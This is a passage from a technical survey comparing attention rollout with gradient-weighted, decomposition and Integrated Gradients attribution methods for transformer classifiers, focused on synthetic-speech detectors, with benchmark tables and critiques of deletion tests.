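The annotated object covered 56% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored about 56%, and rollout scored lower than that. On the text task, the answer took up about 3 of 153 tokens, so a uniform map would have scored about 2%. Rollout's 23.1% is far above that, though still far below the other methods' scores.

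These figures are of little use for judging AST, which is an encoder, and Deiseroth and colleagues note that rollout was designed for encoders. On images, much of the rollout score fell on the last two patches, which they suspect was due to the causal mask. The mask alone should favour the first patches, so something else may have contributed. The benchmark also measures agreement with annotations, not the effect of removing parts of the input. The result is mainly a warning for anyone applying rollout to a generative language model that takes sound as input.

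A more relevant test, and a more favourable one, comes from factory inspection. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, argue that an explanation method tends to be more faithful when it reads the operations by which the model itself moves information. Rollout reads the attention matrices, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. They trained a small image transformer with 12 layers and a CLS token to classify defects on maps of silicon wafers, and ran deletion tests with zeros as the fill. The results for this one model were:

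| Order of removal | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.22 |
| Last-layer attention from CLS | 0.37 |
| Random order | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 |

Rollout did much better than random order and better than the last layer's attention, which supports combining the layers. It scored 0.21, averaged over three training runs. Its score of 0.69 on the insertion test was consistent with these comparisons.

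The paper also compares rollout with Grad-CAM on three other networks, where Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53. Grad-CAM did no better than random order on the two convolutional networks, which makes the comparison less impressive.

RISE masks random parts of the image thousands of times and gives more importance to the parts that were visible when the class score was high. It needed 4,000 runs per image, while rollout needed one. Part of RISE's lead may come from the deletion test, since both RISE and the test replaced pixels with zeros.

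Rollout's deletion scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across the defect classes of wafers, but the score for wafers without defects was 0.59. The absence of a defect has no particular location, so masking any one part of the wafer need not lower the classifier's score for that class. Deletion tests on speech detectors may have the same problem with the bona fide class. If a detector classifies speech as genuine because it finds no artefacts, masking segments won't remove the basis for that decision, and the test may reveal little about the map.

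When Jia and colleagues replaced the zeros with a blurred version of the image, rollout's deletion score rose from 0.22 to 0.69, and rollout fell behind two of the three Grad-CAM pairings. They explain that blurring may leave enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise it. This is plausible for wafers, where zero also stands for empty background, but switching to a fairly ordinary fill still removed rollout's advantage.

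The ranking also changed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of damaged and undamaged products. The image transformer was pretrained on general photographs and then fine-tuned. Rollout's deletion score was 0.77, worse than RISE's 0.66 and worse than Grad-CAM on any of the other networks, but better than the 0.86 for the last layer's attention. Yet the rollout map overlapped with the annotated damage more than any other map in the comparison (0.24, against 0.12 for RISE on the same model), so rollout would have looked like the best explanation if judged only by the annotations.

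The comparison on MVTec AD used a single training run, and the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Pretraining is one possible cause, because it may leave attention patterns that no longer match the fine-tuned decision. This matters for audio because detectors built on AST and wav2vec 2.0 are usually pretrained and fine-tuned, like the model that gave the poor result. Together with Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's mixed results on text, these findings show that an analyst can't assume a good deletion score on one model will hold for another.

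### Evidence from speech models

For speech, one of the most detailed comparisons of attention with masking concerns cross-attention in a speech-to-text model. The model's encoder processes the sound and its decoder produces the text. Cross-attention determines how much the decoder takes from each encoder position when it produces a word. The comparison raises the same question of whether attention shows which sounds mattered, although it involves neither a classifier nor rollout.

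*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-attention weights with importance maps made by masking each spectrogram in 20,000 different ways. In its multilingual models, attention averaged over all heads and layers had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with these maps. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, about 24% to 40%. The paper instead treats the correlation itself as a share, and says that attention accounts for 49% to 63% of the input's relevance.

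The researchers then tested whether the mixing of information in the encoder explained the gap between attention and influence. They masked the encoder's output vectors instead of the spectrogram to remove the effect of this mixing. The correlations rose by only 0.03 to 0.18, to between 0.52 and 0.75. If the same pattern holds in classifiers, much of the gap has other causes, such as the lengths of the value vectors, and would remain even if rollout corrected perfectly for mixing.

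The researchers also ran a deletion test on a smaller, English-only model. They scored each map by how much the errors in the transcript increased, so higher is better. Cross-attention scored 41.2. The masking-based map scored 91.3 with its frequency detail and 52.9 when reduced to one value per moment, so most of the gap between the two methods came from discarding frequency. A rollout map of wav2vec 2.0 has no frequency detail either, so even a faithful one may be imprecise about what a detector depends on. AST maps keep some frequency detail, which is a reason not to reduce them to a time curve before testing.

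The main argument for using attention is its speed. Computing the masking-based maps for this model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the test recordings and extracting the attention took about two and a half minutes.

An explanation should also stay stable when the recording changes in ways that don't matter. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) found that small, deliberately designed changes to the audio could substantially alter the maps for synthetic-music detectors, including AST, without changing the predicted labels. They tested Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, but they did not test rollout, so its stability under such changes remains an open question.

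None of the audio studies discussed so far reports a deletion or insertion test of plain rollout on a classifier. *Listening with Attention* comes closest, but it tested speech recognisers and combined rollout with gradients. The amount of computation can hardly be the obstacle. A deletion test that uses 40 segments and compares the map's order with 20 random orders takes about 820 runs of the detector per recording, far fewer than the 3,000 that Bolaños and colleagues used to explain one recording.

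## Methods that correct or replace rollout

Most proposed corrections still multiply matrices across layers, as rollout does, but change the matrices being multiplied. Each correction addresses only one or two of rollout's faults.

### Weighting attention by its effect on a class

Rollout gives the same map for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map class-specific by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. For each layer, starting from R = I, they compute

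$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\right],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

A holds the attention weights of one head, and ∇A holds the derivative of the chosen class score with respect to each weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and 𝔼ₕ averages over the heads. Multiplying by R converts weights on positions into weights on input tokens, as in rollout. Adding the old R accounts for the residual connection. If the classifier has a CLS token, the CLS row of the final R is the map. Lau and colleagues used this rule in their voice disorder study.

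The gradient also helps with attention sinks. If a token has a short value vector, changing the attention it receives hardly affects the score, so the gradient for that attention is small and the token loses most of its weight in the map.

In the earlier detector with a single attention layer, the gradient for each token equals its evidence, so ∇A ⊙ A gives contributions of −0.7 for the consonant, 0.8 for the vowel and 0.4 for the silence. Raw attention ranked the consonant first, although the consonant counted against the spoof verdict. The new rule sets the consonant's negative contribution to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged.

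Dropping the negative term hides how close the decision was, because the remaining contributions add up to 1.2 but the score was only 0.5. A reader also can't distinguish the consonant, which counted strongly towards bona fide, from a sound that had no effect. The rule drops negative terms before averaging the heads, so contributions of 0.8 and −0.8 from two heads for the same token average to 0.4, although their effects cancel. For a two-class detector, a second map for the bona fide score recovers much of the missing evidence.

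The size of the gradients causes another problem. For two layers, the rule gives

$$R=I+\bar A_1+\bar A_2+\bar A_2\bar A_1$$

If typical entries of Ā are about 0.01, a path through both layers contributes only about 0.0001. The map is then nearly a sum of single-layer maps and omits most of the mixing that rollout was designed to trace. Multiplying the class scores by 100 would not change any decision, but it would multiply the single-layer terms by 100 and the two-layer term by 10,000. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the analyst differentiates a probability or the unscaled score it is computed from.

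The method requires one forward and one backward pass per class. On an image transformer, Chefer and colleagues removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Removing the highest-ranked patches first gave 20.05 for rollout and 17.32 for their method (lower is better). Removing the lowest-ranked first gave 53.10 for rollout and 54.61 for their method (higher is better). Using gradients therefore improved the results modestly on a model for which rollout already worked fairly well.

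### Detectors without a CLS token

Grinberg and colleagues adapted this rule to Wav2Vec2-AASIST, a detector of synthetic speech without a CLS token. Their method, Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR), computes R in the same way and then averages its rows with the weights

$$\omega_t=\left\lVert\left(\mathbb{E}_h[\nabla A_N]\right)_t\right\rVert_2$$

Here A_N is the attention matrix of the last transformer layer and t is one of its rows. A final frame gets a large weight if the score is sensitive to what that frame attends to.

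GATR subtracts the identity matrix from R before averaging, because R's diagonal entries were much higher than the others. This also removes the credit for information that a frame carried through the residual connections alone. If the final silence supplies its evidence that way, GATR could underrate it.

The method again takes one forward and one backward pass. Grinberg and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM and with two gradient-based approximations of Shapley values, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP. They replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise and measured the area under the curve of the detector's equal error rate. They used ASVspoof 2019 and In-The-Wild, a collection with more realistic recording conditions:

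| Method | ASVspoof 2019, highest-ranked masked (higher is better) | ASVspoof 2019, lowest-ranked masked (lower is better) | In-The-Wild, highest-ranked masked | In-The-Wild, lowest-ranked masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 25.75 | 12.74 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 42.41 | 18.16 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 39.80 | 23.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 32.78 | 26.48 |

GATR was the best method for finding sounds the detector did not need. It ranked third of four at finding sounds whose removal caused errors on ASVspoof 2019, and last on In-The-Wild. Redundant cues could explain this pattern, since the sounds GATR ranks highest may be enough for the decision without being necessary.

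The methods' time resolution may also affect the comparison. GATR stretches one score per 20-millisecond token over the waveform, whereas the SHAP methods can score individual samples. Replacing scattered samples with noise damages the whole recording, which would raise the error rate in both tests. This would help GradientSHAP in one test and hurt it in the other. Subtracting the second area from the first removes some of this effect, and GradientSHAP then leads GATR by 17.5 to 12.3 on ASVspoof 2019 and by 24.3 to 13.0 on In-The-Wild. A control that masked random time steps at each method's resolution would better show whether resolution matters.

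In a test on PartialSpoof, whose recordings mix genuine and spoofed passages, GATR had the highest rank accuracy, which is the share of the highest-scoring moments that fell in spoofed passages. It scored 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the next best method. DeepSHAP was slightly ahead on the share of the total score that fell in those passages, at 0.45 to 0.44. GradientSHAP gave the spoofed passages less importance than the genuine ones, despite its strong results in the masking test.

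The methods also gave conflicting results about what the detector used. On ASVspoof 2019, Grad-CAM gave more importance to speech, while DeepSHAP gave more to the parts without speech. Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR for further analysis because it did best on most of their measures.

With GATR, the parts without speech scored highest for genuine recordings in both ASVspoof 2019 and In-The-Wild, but the results for spoofs differed between the two datasets. Quiet speech scored highest on ASVspoof 2019 but lowest on In-The-Wild, where loud speech scored highest. A pattern found in a few recordings from one dataset may therefore not hold elsewhere.

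Plain rollout was not among the methods compared, so these results don't show how much the gradients improve on it.

### Measuring the vectors

Decomposition methods replace the attention weights with measurements of what each token actually adds. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, call theirs ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. They use a result from Kobayashi and colleagues: once the network has processed an input, one can write the output of an attention block as a sum with one vector for each incoming token, plus a constant:

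$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+\text{constant}$$

$$T_i(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}L\left(\sum_h W_O^hA_{ij}^hW_V^hx_j+\delta_{ij}x_i\right)$$

For each head h, the matrix W_V turns the incoming vector x_j into a value vector, which is multiplied by the attention weight A_ij and then transformed by W_O. The term δ_ij is 1 when i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise, so it adds the residual connection only to the token's own part. Layer normalisation is represented by L, which subtracts the mean and applies the learned factors, and by division by the standard deviation σ_i. The formula uses the actual sizes of the value vectors and the residual connection, whereas rollout ignores the size of the value vectors and assumes a size for the residual connection.

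The next step is to turn these vectors into shares. Kobayashi and colleagues used their lengths, but ALTI measures how close each vector is to the output:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI puts the shares into a matrix C for each layer and multiplies the matrices in the same order as rollout.

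Suppose a vowel adds the vector (3, 1), a consonant adds (2, −4) and a silence adds (−2, 4). The last two cancel, so the output is (3, 1). Scoring by vector length ranks the consonant and the silence, at about 4.5 each, above the vowel, at about 3.2. ALTI gives the vowel the whole score and the other two zero. But removing the consonant would change the output to (1, 5), so removing a token that scores zero can still have an effect.

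Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on text by removing up to half of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. The results below are for BERT. The first four methods multiply the layers in the same way and differ only in how they fill the matrices:

| Method | Short reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 |
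| Vector lengths | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| ALTI with Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.286 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 |

Correcting for the value vectors, the residual connection and normalisation brought a moderate gain when the method used only the vectors' lengths. Most of the improvement came from also using their direction. ALTI's maps also varied less than those of the gradient-based methods across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points.

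ALTI needs only a forward pass, but it computes a vector for every pair of tokens. For AST, with 1,214 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, that is about 1.1 billion numbers per layer, or 4.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A four-second recording in wav2vec 2.0 has 199 tokens and needs only about 120 megabytes per layer. A program can save memory by processing one row at a time. The formula above assumes that normalisation follows the attention heads, as in BERT. AST normalises before them, so an analyst would have to adapt the decomposition.

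ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the final classifier, so it gives the same map for every class. *GlobEnc* (2022) presents a related method that uses vector lengths and includes the normalisation after the feed-forward network. According to *GlobEnc*, the two normalisation steps in a layer counteract each other, so an accurate analysis needs both. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation step to ALTI made a negligible difference. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the whole layer with Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes.

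*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) extends the decomposition by keeping a separate vector for each input token through the whole network, then converting these vectors into values for the prediction. ALTI instead reduces the vectors to shares after each layer, which loses their direction before the next one. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed gradient-based and other vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests. The method still depends on a chosen rule for dividing the output of a non-linear function among the tokens, because no division is uniquely correct.

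Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the class score, dividing it among the parts of each layer in turn. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in every layer are meant to add up to the score. Early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has rules for attention as well. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form:

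$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde\nabla_x z$$

Here z is the class score, and the tilde marks a gradient computed with modified rules for the non-linear functions, attention and normalisation. One backward pass gives class-specific scores, which can be negative.

Dividing relevance in proportion to contributions can be unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If two sounds contribute 2 and −1.9 to a sum of 0.1, and that sum has a relevance of 1, their shares are 20 and −19. Adding a small constant to the denominator limits this, but then the shares no longer add up exactly to the original relevance.

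LRP also needs a rule for every type of layer, which makes it harder to implement than Chefer and colleagues' method. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this by applying the rules to the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how even a correct implementation can give different results from deleting one token at a time.

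### Giving some heads more weight

A simpler correction keeps the attention weights but replaces the plain average over heads. *GMAR* weights each head by the total size of its gradients:

$$w_h=\frac{\sum|G_h|}{\sum_k\sum|G_k|}$$

G_h holds the gradients of the predicted class score for head h. On an image transformer, this method improved the deletion score from rollout's 12.17 to 10.62 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 11.97 to 12.15 (higher is better). Grad-CAM did better on deletion (10.09) but worse on insertion (10.75).

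The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass. Since it uses absolute values, a head that counts strongly against the class gets as much weight as one that supports it. The published algorithm also combines the layers differently from standard rollout. It puts layer 1 on the left and adds the identity only after each multiplication, so with two layers, the result has no term for layer 1's attention alone. Anyone using the method should check the code for this.

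LEAF-X, the method for speech recognisers in *Listening with Attention*, gives more weight to heads that focus on a few frames. It measures focus by entropy, which is zero when a head attends to a single frame and highest when it attends equally to all T frames:

$$w_h=\left(1-\frac{H_h}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau},\qquad H_h=-\sum_t a_{h,t}\log a_{h,t}$$

Here a_{h,t} is the head's attention to frame t, and τ controls how strongly the method favours focused heads. With 200 frames and τ = 1, a head that attends equally to four frames gets a weight of 0.74, and one that attends equally to all 200 gets 0.

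A head that puts all its attention on an attention sink gets the maximum weight of 1. One version of LEAF-X multiplies by gradients, which should reduce such a head's values. But the algorithm then rescales each head's values to sum to 1, which restores the sink's full weight.

The basic version needs one forward pass. Using gradients adds a backward pass for each token (a word or word fragment) the model transcribes. The full version also switches off attention to the audio in one layer at a time to measure how much each layer matters. The large version of Whisper has 32 decoder layers, so a transcript of 20 tokens could need 640 extra runs.

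On Whisper, the full method has a deletion score of 0.45, compared with 0.65 for Integrated Gradients, 0.60 for occlusion and 0.58 for raw attention. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but the study's formula measures the drop in a fragment's log-probability, which should be larger for a better map. The ranking is therefore valid only if the normalisation of the scores reverses the scale, which the study doesn't explain.

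The paper also plots insertion and deletion curves and reports that they support LEAF-X, but gives no numbers for them. Without the entropy weights, LEAF-X scored barely better than raw attention on deletion, even though it still used rollout, gradients and the layer weights. So if the scores are valid, most of the advantage over raw attention depends on choosing the heads.

Combining only the last half of the layers gave 0.47, compared with 0.45 for all layers, a difference smaller than the estimated variation between runs.

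### Leaving attention aside

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, explain three detectors without using attention weights. Each detector passes the frame vectors from WavLM to a different second network, called AASIST, CA-MHFA or SLS, which produces the spoof score. The researchers use Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the actual one:

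$$\text{IG}_i=(h_i-h'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(H'+\alpha(H-H')\right)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the second network, H holds the WavLM vectors for the recording, and H′ is the reference. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from H′ to H.

This avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients. Suppose a score rises with the strength of a buzz up to strength 1 and then stays constant. For a buzz of strength 2, the gradient is zero even though the buzz raised the score. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the buzz raised the score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the recording and the reference.

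Staněk and colleagues use the average WavLM vector of genuine speech, repeated for every frame, as the reference. They then add up the attributions for each moment. A positive total is evidence for a spoof and a negative total is evidence for genuine speech, so a badly joined syllable and a natural breath can have opposite signs.

Three researchers examined the strongest regions in 100 recordings from ASVspoof 5 and classified what they heard, which took about 40 hours of work in total. To check the results, the team altered the suspected cues in the whole evaluation set and measured the equal error rate again:

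| Detector | Main cue according to the annotations | Unaltered | Silence masked | Loud phonemes masked | 1,000–1,600 Hz weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Silence and background sound | 4.06% | 5.08% | 17.81% | 4.53% |
| CA-MHFA | Individual phonemes | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.17% | 5.55% |
| SLS | Word boundaries and the overall spectrum | 3.98% | 4.54% | 4.03% | 4.53% |

Staněk and colleagues interpret these results as support for the annotations. The evidence is strongest for AASIST's sensitivity to silence. With the decision threshold unchanged, masking silence raised the share of spoofs that AASIST accepted as genuine from 4.06% to 99.99%. Under the same conditions, SLS accepted 47.01% of spoofs and CA-MHFA accepted 5.50%.

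But AASIST's equal error rate rose by only about one percentage point. Almost all scores moved towards bona fide, and a new threshold could separate spoofs from genuine recordings nearly as well as before. The mask itself could cause such a shift, because it replaced 90% of each silent frame's vector with the average silence from genuine recordings. Silence strongly affects AASIST's score, but this result is weak evidence that AASIST needs silence to tell the two classes apart.

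Masking loud phonemes had almost no effect on CA-MHFA, the detector that supposedly relies on phonemes, but quadrupled AASIST's error rate. Staněk and colleagues suggest that CA-MHFA switched to relying on other consonants and word boundaries. The mask may also have missed the relevant sounds, since it removed only the loudest frames and the annotations often marked consonants such as "s". They suggest that AASIST treated the edited frames as signs of a spoof. That should mainly have caused it to reject genuine speech, but the share of accepted spoofs rose more, to 22.41%, than the share of rejected genuine recordings, which rose to 8.73%.

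Weakening the frequency band raised SLS's error rate by 0.55 percentage points, about as much as it raised AASIST's, so this test doesn't show that SLS relies on the spectrum more than the others do. None of the tests masked word boundaries specifically.

Another test reduced the difference between loud and quiet sounds, much as some audio compression does. Error rates rose to between 6.78% and 7.67%, mostly because the detectors rejected more genuine speech. This fits the annotations, which linked many confident errors to heavy compression.

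These attribution maps start from WavLM's output, where each frame already contains information from other moments. They therefore explain how the second network uses the frames, but not where the frames' content came from, which rollout estimates. An analyst could combine the two by using the size of each frame's attribution as its row weight in rollout, but Staněk and colleagues did not test this.

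For a map with 40 segments, occlusion needs 41 forward passes, one for the original and one for each masked version. Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each step along the path, so the 100 steps that Ferrando and colleagues used in their text experiments take 200 passes, about five times as many. If the analysis starts from WavLM's output, however, WavLM runs only once and only the second network repeats its calculation. Integrated Gradients also needs the same number of passes for any number of segments, while occlusion needs one more for each segment, so Integrated Gradients compares better when an analyst wants a score for every frame.

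Occlusion gives more direct evidence about a particular change, because it measures the verdict after replacing a sound with a known fill. Integrated Gradients divides a score difference along a path of blended vectors that may not correspond to any real recording, but it can reveal cues that occlusion misses when masking one segment at a time. In the earlier example, a vowel and a silence are each enough for a spoof verdict, so masking either one alone changes nothing. If the detector responds to both cues in the same way, Integrated Gradients assigns each half of their combined effect. Running the detector three more times, with the vowel, the silence and then both masked, would show that either cue is enough on its own.
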